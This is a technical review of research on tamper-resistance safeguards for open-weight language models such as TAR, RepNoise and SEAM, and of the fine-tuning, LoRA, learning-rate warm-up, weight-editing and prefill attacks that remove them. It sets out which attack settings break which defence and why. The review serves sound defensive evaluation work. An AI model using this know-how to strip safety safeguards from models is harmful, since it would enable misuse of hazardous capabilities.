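The simplest test repeated the designers' attacks with new random seeds. The code behind RepNoise's published results gave the model the attacker's examples in a fixed order and always picked the most probable next token, so each attack had only one possible outcome. Qi's group shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, the most successful of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as a model with no defence.

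The published figures were accurate. The same code reproduced them with shuffling switched off, and they fell inside the range of the five shuffled runs. But that range was wide, and Rosati and colleagues had published a single result from it.

TAR gave a similar result. The table shows three full fine-tuning attacks from the original TAR paper, each run for 1,000 steps on the forget set at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The scores are for the biology questions in WMDP, on which the undefended model gets about 70%.

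| Batch size | Learning-rate schedule | Result in the original TAR paper | Best of five reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Constant | No recovery | Above 60% |
| 64 | Constant | About 45% | Above 60% |
| 64 | 30-step warm-up, then constant | No recovery | Above 60% |

Luck cannot explain the scores of 60% on the biology test, although taking the best of several noisy results can exaggerate a small effect. The test has 1,273 questions, and a model that guesses every answer will average 25%, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. A score of 60% is nearly thirty standard errors higher, so the model had certainly regained the ability to answer in those runs.

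An attacker can also pick the best run. Testing a fine-tuned model is cheap, and nothing stops the attacker from discarding the failures. If an attack works for a fraction p of random seeds, the chance that at least one of n runs works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works one time in five has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs. A defence that usually stops a given attack therefore makes the attacker run it a few more times, which takes a little more effort.

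### A standard trainer

A trainer is the program that fine-tunes a model by feeding in the examples, computing the loss and updating the weights. The RepNoise and TAR teams had each written their own. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face, which maintains open-source machine-learning software, and kept the same data and main settings. The attacks on RepNoise became stronger and more consistent, leaving the defended model as vulnerable as the undefended one. The attacks on TAR also became more consistent and generally more successful.

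Part of the reason, in RepNoise's case, was a mistake in the original attack code. An attacker wants the model to learn harmful answers, so the loss should cover only the answers. The original code also computed it on the questions and on padding, the filler tokens that bring short examples up to a common length. In an example with 100 answer tokens and 300 others, three-quarters of the terms in the loss would have nothing to do with producing the answer. The attack that RepNoise originally withstood was therefore weaker than it appeared.

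The new set-up also differed in other ways, such as sampling the model's replies at random instead of always taking the most probable token, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that mistake. But the defended model did no better than the undefended Llama model in the same set-up.

In RepNoise's test set, 75.3% of the questions also appeared in the data used to train and attack the defence. Qi's group built a clean version with up to 4,986 attack examples and 699 test questions, which did not overlap with each other or with the defence's training data. Models with and without RepNoise again showed no significant difference after attack.

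Tamirisa and colleagues, who designed TAR, had reached much the same conclusion about RepNoise using a different method. In their refusal tests, jailbreak prompts succeeded against RepNoise 18.8% of the time before fine-tuning and 74.5% afterwards, averaged over five attacks.

These results count against RepNoise, but they don't quite show that it blocks only the attacks it was tuned on. RepNoise simulates no attacks during training, and it failed against the attacks in its own paper once someone ran them properly, so the fault lay in the testing. TAR better supports the critics' view because its designers trained it against a definite list of attacks.

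### A gentler start

For TAR, Qi and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule of the attack in the last row of the table. They lengthened the warm-up from 30 steps to 100 and then decayed the learning rate along a cosine curve instead of holding it constant. The data, optimiser, batch size, peak learning rate and number of steps stayed the same.

With the original schedule, results varied a lot between seeds and the attack sometimes failed, but with the new one it consistently recovered most of the model's biology score. Qi's group estimates that either version takes about 8.8 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, so the attacker needs no extra compute.

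The successful attack was also milder than the original. Its learning rates, summed over all 1,000 steps, come to about half the original's total. A designer who assumes that stronger attacks use higher learning rates and more steps would not think to test this one.

Other modest changes also largely broke TAR. One was replacing full fine-tuning with LoRA and leaving the other settings unchanged, a weakness TAR's designers had already reported. Another was training on harmless text from the retain set with the gentler schedule.

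### Why the gentle start works

The attacker's loss curves may help explain why a milder attack succeeded. When Qi's group fine-tuned TAR without a long warm-up, the loss shot up during the first few steps and the gradients were enormous, a condition known as gradient explosion. With the 100-step warm-up, most of the spike disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

This suggests that TAR's released weights sit somewhere precarious. A first step of ordinary size lands the model in a region where the loss is very high and the gradients are huge, and the model's performance breaks down. A long warm-up avoids this by making the early steps tiny. If the learning rate rises in a straight line over W steps to a peak of η, then at step t it is

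η(t) = η · t / W

With W = 100, the first step is one-hundredth of full size, and the first ten steps add up to 0.55η. Without a warm-up, they add up to 10η, about eighteen times as much.

Qi and colleagues suspect that the large gradients cause large, unintended changes to the weights. But these attacks used AdamW, which divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so a gradient a hundred times larger does not produce a step a hundred times larger. More likely, the first full-size steps overshoot because the loss surface is so steep, and the huge gradients that follow inflate the running average. Later steps would then be very small until the average came down again, which would help explain why the attacker's loss can stay high for hundreds of steps after the initial spike. Qi's group did not test this explanation.

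TAR's training attacks make this kind of defence easy to learn. All six started at the full learning rate with no warm-up, so any weights that disrupted a full-size first step would score well, even if they could not withstand a slow start. Adding the new 100-step warm-up to these attacks would not have fixed this by itself, because each simulated attack lasted only 64 steps.

Tamirisa and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with entropy, hoping to avoid a defence that acted only in the first few steps. The curves from Qi's group suggest that the finished model still depends heavily on those early steps.

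The evidence may not support this diagnosis as firmly as the paper's boldest sentence implies. An appendix calls gradient explosion "the key reason", but the main text says only that TAR's effectiveness "may rely on" early instability. The best evidence is that changing the schedule changed the outcome. The new schedule altered both the warm-up and the later decay, but the spike comes in the first few steps and the decay starts only after step 100, so the warm-up is the much likelier cause. However, some seeds recovered the biology score with no warm-up, so early instability seems to make attacks unreliable without always preventing them.

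### The precedent in image recognition

Something similar had happened in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, with changes that a person would hardly notice but that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Attackers commonly use gradients to find these changes, leaving the weights alone and adjusting the pixels in whatever direction raises the classifier's loss.

Many early defences seemed to stop these attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR conference and got past seven of them. They showed that a defence can stop an attacker's gradient from leading to an adversarial example without making such examples any rarer, a problem they called obfuscated gradients. The classifier can still be fooled by an attacker who finds these examples another way.

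*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three ways a defence can obstruct gradient-based attacks. Some defences include steps that have no usable gradient or are numerically unstable. Others add randomness, so the gradient changes every time. Others pass the input through the network repeatedly, which can make the gradient explode or shrink to almost nothing. Athalye and his co-authors developed a separate way round each.

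Qi and colleagues cite this history as a general warning and do not call TAR a case of obfuscated gradients, but the two are closely similar. Both disrupt the attacker's search without removing what the attacker is looking for, so testing with only the standard search will overestimate how well the defence works.

TAR is in one respect easier to overcome than the defences attacked in 2018. Those attackers often had to approximate a missing or misleading gradient, whereas TAR's gradient still leads to the hazardous knowledge if the attacker takes small enough steps. But slowing an attacker down is more useful when the attack is long, and undoing TAR means retraining a model over hundreds of steps, while fooling a classifier means altering one image.

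If a defence works mainly by disrupting gradient descent, an attack that uses no gradients should bypass it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tested two such attacks on safeguards that included TAR and SEAM. One edits the weights directly to suppress refusal, and the other supplies the opening words of the model's answer. The attacks raised the rate of successful harmful requests from below 10% to between 16% and 97%. At the low end of that range, the safeguards held up fairly well.

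### How TAR's designers replied

TAR's test attacks had reused example orders from its training because of a bug in a Hugging Face software component that distributes data across several processors. Tamirisa and colleagues found the bug after confirming the variation between seeds, and report that the component was replacing the user's random seed with a default one.

They then repeated a 1,000-step attack five times with different orders. In all five runs, the attacker's loss stayed on its high plateau for 500 steps before the runs diverged. They narrowed their claim from thousands of steps to hundreds and published new scores from 500-step attacks. TAR's average biology score after attack rose from 31.3% to 35.2%. RMU's rose more, from 57.7% to 64.9%, so TAR's lead grew. The list of attacks also changed between the two versions, so the software fault can't account for all of either rise.

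The fault accidentally revealed that TAR's apparent resistance depended partly on the order of the attacker's examples. TAR appeared to withstand 1,000 steps or more when the examples came in an order used in its training, but it withstood 1,000 steps only some of the time when the order was new. Nobody had intended the defence to depend on the order, so this is strong evidence for the critics' view.

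But the reply also shows that the critics' view is too strong if it means that TAR stops only its training attacks. The plateau at 500 steps holds for new orders and for nearly all the attacks in the corrected suite, even though the simulated attacks were at most 64 steps long.

The two groups' findings are compatible, because every attack that Qi and colleagues ran on TAR lasted 1,000 steps. That length was fair, since the original paper gave 1,000 to 5,000 steps as a realistic attacker's budget. The results refute the original claim, but they don't show that TAR fails within the 500 steps now claimed for it. The longest warm-up tested in the corrected paper is still 30 steps, so this evidence doesn't show whether a longer warm-up would defeat TAR within 500 steps. That may matter little to an attacker, because going from 500 steps to 1,000 only doubles the computing bill.

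Tamirisa and colleagues also corrected a second fault in TAR, independently of Qi's group. In tests by Qi's group, the first release scored at chance on the biology questions in their usual format, but above 45% when the same questions were put in Llama-3's chat format and a person or GPT-4o read the answers. Tamirisa's group attributes this weakness to a retain set containing a good deal of text that belonged in the forget set, which trained the model to keep some of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. After they cleaned the data and retrained, the newer release no longer had this weakness, though it often answers harmless biology questions with gibberish.

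### What an average hides

The critics also object to TAR's main table, which gives one average for each subject. Of the 28 biology attacks originally listed, 20 fine-tuned the model on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which both groups found could defeat TAR, so the most effective type of attack made up one-fourteenth of the biology average.

An invented case shows how little that can matter to the average. Take the corrected suite of 26 attacks, with its average of 35.2%, and suppose that two of them restored the undefended model's full 70.5%. The other 24 would then average

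(26 × 35.2 − 2 × 70.5) / 24 = 32.3%

So two complete failures would raise the average by only about 3 points, from 32.3% to 35.2%. TAR would have failed completely against anyone who used either attack, but a reader who saw 35.2% would think it had resisted attacks only slightly less well.

A designer can also improve an average by adding tests, without improving the defence. If this suite gained another 24 attacks that also averaged 32.3%, the overall average would drop to 33.8%, but the same two attacks would still work on the unchanged model. Such averages depend on the mix of tests as much as on the defence, and they overstate the amount of independent evidence when most of the tests are variations on one recipe.

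The same thing happens within each attack, because the corrected paper averages over three seeds. If two runs left the model at 25% and the third restored it to 60%, the published score would be 36.7%, suggesting a partial recovery that occurred in none of the runs. The mean is a reasonable guide for an average user who fine-tunes the model once and might damage a safeguard by accident, but the relevant figure for an attacker who can try three times is 60%, because they can keep the best result.

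### What the critics ask for

Qi and colleagues want designers to state which changes to the weights a defence should withstand, and then to test that claim as hard as they can. They do not ask for unbreakable defences. They accept that TAR makes some attacks harder, that such methods might improve, and that protection against accidental damage would be useful even if it did nothing against a determined attacker.

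Some of the recommendations are routine. Designers should run every attack with several seeds and report the worst result, use widely tested attack software, and check a wide range of harmless abilities for damage. These steps would have revealed the seed and trainer problems in both defences.

Their other main demand is for adaptive attacks, which a tester designs for a specific defence after working out how it operates. A list of attacks drawn up beforehand would include the right one only by luck. Qi's group, for example, saw the loss spike, guessed that TAR depended on it and chose a longer warm-up to prevent it.

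Adaptive testing is hard to do well, especially for people testing their own work. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes how its authors broke thirteen published defences for image classifiers, even though the designers of those defences had already tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the paper concludes that adaptive testing cannot be automated. This limits what a standard toolkit such as TamperBench can do. A search over 40 combinations of settings may well find a good learning rate, but it won't detect a loss spike and diagnose its cause.

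A designer could fairly object that this demand has no end, because somebody may always think of another adaptive attack. That is a good reason to make narrower claims. On the published evidence, TAR's claim might be that its biology safeguard on Llama-3-8B-Instruct usually survives 500 steps of full fine-tuning at learning rates up to 4 × 10⁻⁵ with a warm-up of 30 steps or less, but can fail against LoRA, and against 1,000 steps with some random seeds.

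## How defences fare against attacks absent from their training

Close study of TAR and RepNoise gives evidence against only those two defences, and the original tests of both were faulty. Another defence might do better. Researchers have since run the same sets of attacks on many models, and some have tried forms of tampering that involve no training.

### TamperBench's nine attacks

TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues presented at the KDD conference in August 2026, is the widest of these tests. Eight of its nine attacks fine-tune the model:

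- Two use harmless text, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA. They represent a user who damages the safeguard by accident.
- Two use harmful questions and answers, again with full fine-tuning and with LoRA.
- One uses harmful material translated into French, because earlier work had found that an attack in one language weakens safeguards in others.
- Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful answers together with the kind of wording that jailbreak prompts use.

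The ninth, an embedding attack, leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model until the model complies.

For each fine-tuning attack, an automated search ran 40 trials on every model, for a total of 6,720 training runs. Each trial used a different combination of learning rate, number of steps (16 to 1,024), schedule and chat format, and the search used earlier results to choose later combinations. The learning rate could go as high as 10⁻³, 25 times the highest rate in TAR's biology training. The embedding attack had fixed settings because one run takes seven or eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run.

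Hossain and colleagues then discarded every trial that cut the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth, and kept the most harmful of the rest. The search optimised only for harmfulness, so the published scores may understate what an attacker could achieve by also searching for settings that preserve ability. Even so, all 21 models had harmfulness scores above 0.74 under at least one attack. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most effective attack.

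Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences, using weights released by the defences' designers. Only one of the five, TAR, trains against simulated fine-tuning. Representation rerouting (RR) disrupts the internal patterns that lead to harmful answers. Contrastive representation learning (CRL) extends RR by pushing the model's representations of harmful prompts close together, so that it cannot distinguish them well enough to answer in detail. Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the model's activations during training, and ReFAT simulates an attack that removes refusal from those activations.

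Fine-tuning of any kind was therefore an unseen attack for four of the five defences. Their failure is good evidence that resistance to one kind of tampering does not carry over to another. The five results are weaker evidence about defences built to resist fine-tuning, because TAR was the only such defence among them.

### Worst case and average

TamperBench also reports each model's average score across the malicious attacks, using the best trial for each attack and excluding those that use harmless text. Hossain and colleagues treat this average as a rough guide to how much an attacker would have to search. If most attacks fail even with well-chosen settings, the attacker will need to try several before finding one that works.

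An earlier version of the paper used much less harmful data. Its LoRA attack had 64 harmful examples, and its jailbreak-tuning attacks had about 100 mixed into 5,000 examples. The KDD version used 1,350 examples for each fine-tuning attack, all of them harmful in the malicious attacks. The table shows both sets of results. GPT-4o mini graded the worst cases, while the averages use grades from a smaller model trained to grade similarly.

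| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Worst case, earlier version | Average, earlier version | Worst case, KDD version | Average, KDD version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.88 | 0.77 | above 0.74 | 0.76 |
| CRL | 0.87 | 0.52 | above 0.74 | 0.70 |
| TAR | about 0.68 | 0.56 | above 0.74 | 0.41 |

Hossain and colleagues called CRL, under the name Triplet, a leading defence in the abstract of the earlier version. After those attacks, the CRL model still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 15% for the undefended model. With the larger datasets, its refusal rate fell to roughly the undefended model's 10%, and its advantage in average harmfulness shrank from 0.25 to 0.06. Qwen3-8B, which has no published tamper-resistance defence, averaged 0.69, slightly better than CRL.

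Other details of the test changed between the two versions, so the extra data may not explain the whole drop. But a separate experiment on an undefended Llama model suggests that the amount of data matters. Raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 increased the best LoRA attacks' scores from about 0.63 to about 0.7, while adding two more optimisers to the search made no difference. CRL seems to make attackers need a larger number of harmful examples, but 1,350 is still a small dataset.

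In the KDD version, TAR is the only one of the five defences that clearly made attacks less reliable. Its model refused 38% of harmful requests on average after attack, while RR, LAT and ReFAT refused about as often as the undefended model. TAR would hinder an attacker who picked a method at random, but one who had read the paper would start with jailbreak-tuning, and the higher average refusal rate offers little protection against that.

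TAR's average also fell from 0.56 to 0.41 when the attacks had more data, though one would expect it to rise. The cap on lost ability may partly explain this. In the earlier version, TAR's model scored only 16% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 44% for the undefended model and about 10% for guessing among the test's ten options. A tenth of 16% is 1.6 percentage points, or nine of the 560 questions in the KDD version, so a few unlucky answers could disqualify a successful attack.

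TAR's score is low partly because the model failed to give the letter of an answer in 22% of its replies. When another language model judged the replies by their meaning, the score rose to 24%, which is still far below the undefended model's.

Hossain and colleagues also trained their own TAR model and attacked it with the five refusal attacks from TAR's original paper. The model averaged 0.717 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.760 without the defence. TAR's effect on refusal therefore looks modest even against the attacks its designers used.

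Hossain and colleagues rebuilt six other defences for the toolkit, and their checks show how easily a narrow test can make a defence look stronger than it is. Booster trains the model so that a single step of harmful fine-tuning has less effect. After a LoRA attack on Llama-2-7B, the harmfulness score was 0.03 with Booster and 0.18 without it, so the attack had done little even to the undefended model. CTRL, which rewrites training data into a form that should favour safe answers, reduced the harmfulness score from 0.58 to 0.37. The CTRL model got only 8% on MMLU-Pro, although ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did just as much damage. RSN-Tune, which retrains only the neurons its designers link to safety, showed no benefit, even with the designers' code.

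### Claimed steps and tested steps

TamperBench's search ranges well outside the conditions TAR was built for. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, stayed much closer to them. They ran full fine-tuning for 500 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, using four attacks adapted from TAR's paper, and tested each model every 100 steps. At step t, they multiplied two numbers:

score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

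Safety is one minus the model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Counting capability in the score penalises a model that becomes safe by losing general capability, and averaging the score over the whole attack distinguishes a safeguard that fails at step 50 from one that fails at step 400.

TAR came last of eleven models. Its safety score averaged 0.917, but its capability score averaged only 0.144. The safety score means that the model answered 8.3% of the biology questions correctly. Random guessing would get about 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a valid answer. The test therefore shows that this attack didn't produce a useful model, but not whether the hazardous knowledge survived.

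The same test gives almost no information about two of the other defences. LAT scored 0.321 and RR 0.297, against 0.316 for an undefended model. Differences this small could easily come from the base models, since the undefended model was Llama 3.1 and the defended ones were built on Llama 3, or from the small sample of 100 questions per benchmark.

These results bear on a gap that Casper and colleagues describe. Designers claim that their defences withstand fine-tuning on tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance for only several hundred steps. Ordinary safety training and unlearning, which aren't designed to resist tampering, usually fail within dozens of steps. Casper and colleagues add that longer-lasting defences tend to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did in Dahlgren and Muhamed's test.

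The different units account for some of the gap. Five hundred steps is 4,000 examples at the batch size of 8 used in Dahlgren and Muhamed's test, and 32,000 at the batch size of 64 used in TAR's. But Tamirisa and colleagues counted steps throughout, so units cannot explain why they cut their claim for TAR from thousands of steps to hundreds.

### Attacks that need no training

TAR is meant to make harmful fine-tuning fail, and SEAM is meant to make it ruin the model. Neither mechanism helps if the attacker doesn't fine-tune. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tested that case by editing the weights to suppress refusal and by supplying the opening words of an answer. It trained its own versions of TAR and SEAM using several small models.

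The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after the weight-editing attack. Success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The range is wide because the two defences performed very differently.

| Set of harmful requests | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
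| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection, which fits its design, since this attack takes no gradient steps. TAR held up better, though it is less clear why. The 33% in its HarmBench row is also less reassuring than it looks, because TAR's model already complied with 29% of those requests before the attack, and another table in the same paper gives 77% after it. For AdvBench, the two tables give 62% and 68%.

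Supplying the opening words was a much weaker attack. On its own, it succeeded at most 13% of the time against either defended 8B model, except for TAR on HarmBench, where it made no real difference. The study used the same opening for every request, so a more carefully chosen one might work better.

The study counted weight editing as successful on a request if any of up to 96 settings produced a harmful answer. An attacker who picks a single setting after testing on other requests does worse. On BeaverTails, that attacker succeeds 58% of the time against SEAM but only 6% against TAR, compared with 5% for TAR under no attack. With ten settings chosen the same way, the rates rise to 70% and 15%. SEAM therefore fails even under the stricter count, but TAR's result on BeaverTails depends heavily on the counting method.

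The study also trained its own TAR models instead of using the designers'. It simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps during training, whereas the published biology version used 64. The original would not necessarily do better, since longer simulated fine-tuning has no obvious bearing on an attack that involves no fine-tuning.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result with different models, including a one-billion-parameter Llama with a self-destructive safeguard and SafeLM, which had safety measures built into its pretraining. The attacks either combined hostile instructions with a pre-written start to the answer or removed refusal from the model's internal representations. Harmful responses rose substantially on safety benchmarks, and the paper recommends testing models at the level of prompts, representations and weights before release.

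### Which changes the defences survived

An attack can be new to a defence because its data, settings, length or method differ from those of the attacks the defence was trained against, or because it doesn't train the model at all. The table groups the published results by what was new about the attack. Attacks that differed in two ways appear under the difference that probably mattered most.

| What changed | Survived | Failed |
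|---|---|---|
| Data | RepNoise and SEAM: categories of harm left out of their training | RepNoise: a different collection of harmful questions. CRL: a larger set of harmful examples |
| Settings | TAR: most changes of optimiser, batch size and schedule, for 500 steps. SEAM: other optimisers and higher learning rates | TAR: a 100-step warm-up, over 1,000 steps. RepNoise: higher learning rates |
| Length | TAR: from 64 steps to 500 | TAR: 1,000 steps, with some random seeds |
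| Method | SEAM: LoRA | TAR: LoRA. RR, CRL, LAT and ReFAT: fine-tuning |
| No training | TAR: weight editing, in part | SEAM: weight editing |

The evidence for the successes is much weaker than the evidence for the failures. SEAM's designers reported every success listed for it against fine-tuning. RepNoise's designers used flawed attack code to measure its success with new categories of harm. Dahlgren and Muhamed provide some outside support for TAR's resistance to longer attacks, but their evidence comes from a model that could hardly answer questions.

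TAR held up best against longer versions of the attacks used in its training, but switching to LoRA defeated it without a longer attack. A defence that withstands many steps of one attack may therefore still take little compute to defeat if the attacker can choose the method.

The list of methods also omits several changes that Casper and colleagues say can weaken a model's safeguards, including pruning (removing some of the weights), quantisation (storing them at lower precision), merging the model with another, and distillation (training a second model to imitate the first). When they wrote, nobody had tested these as attacks on tamper-resistance defences. People often prune, quantise and merge models for ordinary reasons, so a defence that failed under one of these changes could fail without any attacker.

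### Small models and long searches

Most of these results come from attacks on models with eight billion parameters or fewer, by testers who could try dozens of settings and keep the best. A sceptic might say that both choices make the danger look greater than it is.

A StrongREJECT score above 0.74 is good evidence that the safeguard no longer works, but it doesn't show how dangerous the model is. A small model can score highly with a convincing answer that wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. The danger depends on the knowledge the model contains, and an 8B model contains far less than the best open-weight models.

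There is little sign that safeguards on larger models are harder to remove. In TamperBench, small models looked safer after attack mainly because their answers were lower in quality. Qwen3-0.6B-Base had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base 0.84, although they refused at similar rates (12% and 10%). If anything, tests on small models understate how harmful a larger model would become.

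The weight-editing attack also worked better on larger models. On BeaverTails, its success rate against SEAM was 38% at one billion parameters, 41% at three billion and 73% at eight billion. Against TAR, it was 16%, 22% and 26%. But the success rate of supplying the opening words fell from 14% against the smallest SEAM model to 6% against the largest, so larger models may resist some attacks better. Attacks have also worked on much larger models that had no purpose-built defence. Lermen's group removed refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model in 2023, and Shi and colleagues sharply reduced it in one with 320 billion.

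The complaint about long searches is weaker, because the search is automatic and only one person has to run it. Whoever finds settings that work can publish the altered model for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Taking the best of 40 trials does exaggerate the success of an attacker who tries once, and it may inflate a score slightly by picking out lucky results.

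These tests leave open how a purpose-built defence would perform in a large model. TamperBench's five published defences all protect the same 8B model, and the versions of TAR and SEAM tested against the weight-editing attack were no larger. A larger model might lose less general ability under a defence like TAR, but training it that way would be far more expensive.

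## Why LoRA gets past defences trained against full fine-tuning

LoRA is the usual way to adapt a large model, and the LoRA attacks that got past TAR used ordinary settings. TAR's designers ran them with a rank of 16, a scaling constant α of 32, and a correction added to all seven of the large matrices in each layer. This gives the attacker about 42 million parameters to train, roughly half a percent of the model's eight billion. These attacks were stronger against TAR than full fine-tuning, even though full fine-tuning can change every parameter.

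### The result

For hazardous knowledge, TAR was trained only against full fine-tuning attacks. Two of the test attacks in each subject used LoRA, at learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵. Tamirisa and colleagues report "varying robustness" to parameter-efficient fine-tuning and to some attacks at learning rates unseen in training. They attribute both weaknesses to the choice of training attacks.

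The clearest comparison is between two of the original 1,000-step attacks, which Qi and colleagues reran. The only difference is that one uses full fine-tuning and the other uses LoRA. Both train on the same biology text with AdamW, a batch size of 64 and a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Full fine-tuning gave different results with different random seeds, while LoRA largely broke the safeguard in both the original tests and the reruns.

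The two groups disagree about how much this weakness matters. TAR's designers expect that future work could easily fix it. Qi's group point out that the original paper did not emphasise the LoRA result in its security claims, and say the weakness could count as a security failure if attackers are allowed to use LoRA. They compare security claims to the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert using a set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is narrow but useful, because the set includes the tools burglars use. Any similar list of tools for attacking open-weight models would have LoRA near the top.

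### Every LoRA change is also a full fine-tuning change

Full fine-tuning could produce any model that LoRA can. Let F be the set of all weights that full fine-tuning could reach from the released model, and let L be the set that LoRA could reach. Then L is a subset of F, and with S for safety and s for the required level, as before:

if S(θ′) ≥ s for every θ′ in F, then S(θ′) ≥ s for every θ′ in L

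No defence can make every model in F safe, because F includes the model as it was before the developer added the safeguard. If one did, it would stop LoRA even without having trained against it. TAR can only make the unsafe models hard for an attacker to find. LoRA's success shows that at least one of them is a low-rank change away from the released weights, and that ordinary training can reach it.

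The subset relation covers where an attack can end up, but the two methods take different routes. Suppose each takes one step of plain gradient descent from the same weights, and let G be the gradient of the loss for the matrix W. Full fine-tuning changes W by −ηG. In LoRA, B starts at zero, which makes the gradient for A zero as well, so only B moves. The resulting change to W is

−η (α/r)² G AᵀA

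For a matrix with 4,096 inputs, AᵀA is a 4096 × 4096 matrix of rank 16. Since A starts random, LoRA's first step uses the same gradient as full fine-tuning, but only along 16 random directions. The two attacks then have different weights, so they compute different gradients. TAR's training used a sample of the paths that full fine-tuning takes through the weights, and that sample did not include LoRA's path.

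Full fine-tuning can also restore the biology score, and it did so consistently when Qi's group used a 100-step warm-up followed by a falling learning rate. LoRA is therefore not the only way to recover the hidden knowledge. However, it succeeds without a warm-up at a learning rate where full fine-tuning often fails, and that difference needs explaining.

### LoRA's absence from training

TAR's training never included LoRA attacks, which is probably part of why LoRA got past it. But this doesn't explain why LoRA succeeded when other unfamiliar attacks failed. The training also didn't include batches of 32 or 128, or runs of 500 steps, and TAR held up against most attacks of those kinds.

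Some of TAR's successes against unfamiliar attacks are less impressive than they look. Two of the test attacks used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, and two used an optimiser called Adadelta, all at learning rates chosen for Adam. Adam rescales each weight's step to roughly the size of the learning rate, whereas SGD multiplies the learning rate by the gradient. If the gradient for all eight billion weights has a total length of 1, a typical weight's component is about 10⁻⁵. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, SGD would move that weight about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per step, a hundred thousand times less than Adam would. Momentum might increase this about tenfold. Adadelta has much the same problem, because people normally run it at a learning rate near 1. Unless TAR's gradients were enormous from the outset, these four attacks would barely have changed the model.

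Most of the remaining attacks that TAR withstood start the same way as its training attacks, with full-sized Adam steps on every weight, whereas LoRA starts very differently.

### How far LoRA moves the weights

The same learning rate has a different effect on the model's weights in full fine-tuning and in LoRA. Adam's first step changes each trained parameter by almost exactly the learning rate η, up or down, regardless of the gradient's size. In full fine-tuning these parameters are the model's weights, while in LoRA they are the entries of B, and any change to B is multiplied by A, whose entries are small, before it affects the weights.

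The size of the effect in TAR's LoRA tests can be derived, though nobody has measured the quantities involved on TAR. The derivation assumes the usual initialisation, in which B is zero and the software draws each entry of A uniformly between −1/√k and 1/√k, where k is the number of inputs to the matrix. With k = 4,096, the limits are ±1/64 and the standard deviation σ of an entry is about 0.0090.

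After the first step, every entry of B is +η or −η. The change to a single weight is the sum of 16 products, each pairing one entry of B with one entry of A, and the whole sum is then multiplied by α/r = 2. The signs are close to random, so the sum grows with the square root of 16:

typical change = (α/r) × η × √r × σ = 2 × η × 4 × 0.0090 ≈ 0.07η

At the same nominal learning rate, LoRA's first step moves a typical weight about one-fourteenth as far as full fine-tuning does. The first step of a LoRA attack at 2 × 10⁻⁵ is therefore about the same size as that of a full fine-tuning attack at 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, and a LoRA attack at 4 × 10⁻⁵ corresponds to full fine-tuning at 2.9 × 10⁻⁶. The ratio is only about one twenty-fifth for one of the seven matrices in each layer, which has 14,336 inputs.

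LoRA's steps grow during the run because A starts moving too. In the extreme case, where every entry of A and B moves the same way at every step and all 16 products reinforce each other, the movement of A adds 32t²η² to the change in each weight after t steps. At η = 2 × 10⁻⁵, this extra term overtakes the original one at around step 113. LoRA therefore has something like a built-in warm-up, which happens to last about as long as the one Qi's group chose.

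The table compares how far different attacks can move a typical weight, assuming every step goes in the same direction. The unit is 2 × 10⁻⁵, the distance covered by one full-sized step. For LoRA, the lower figure is for a fixed A and the higher one is for the extreme case.

| Attack | First step | First 10 steps | First 100 steps | Result against TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no warm-up | 1 | 10 | 100 | Depends on the seed |
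| Full fine-tuning, 30-step warm-up | 0.03 | 1.8 | 86 | Depends on the seed |
| Full fine-tuning, 100-step warm-up | 0.01 | 0.6 | 51 | Consistently succeeds |
| LoRA, no warm-up | 0.07 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 7 to 14 | Largely succeeds |
| Full fine-tuning at 2 × 10⁻⁶, no warm-up | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | TAR's resistance varies |

The first four results come from 1,000-step runs, and the last from the 500-step tests in TAR's corrected paper.

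The column for the first ten steps fits the results best. By then, the two attacks that reliably work have each moved a typical weight by less than one unit. The pattern is gone after 100 steps, because the attack with the long warm-up has moved the weights several times as far as LoRA has. This is what one would expect if TAR's protection depends on disrupting training early, as the gradient explosion seen by Qi and colleagues suggests. An attack that avoids this early disruption can apparently take larger steps later.

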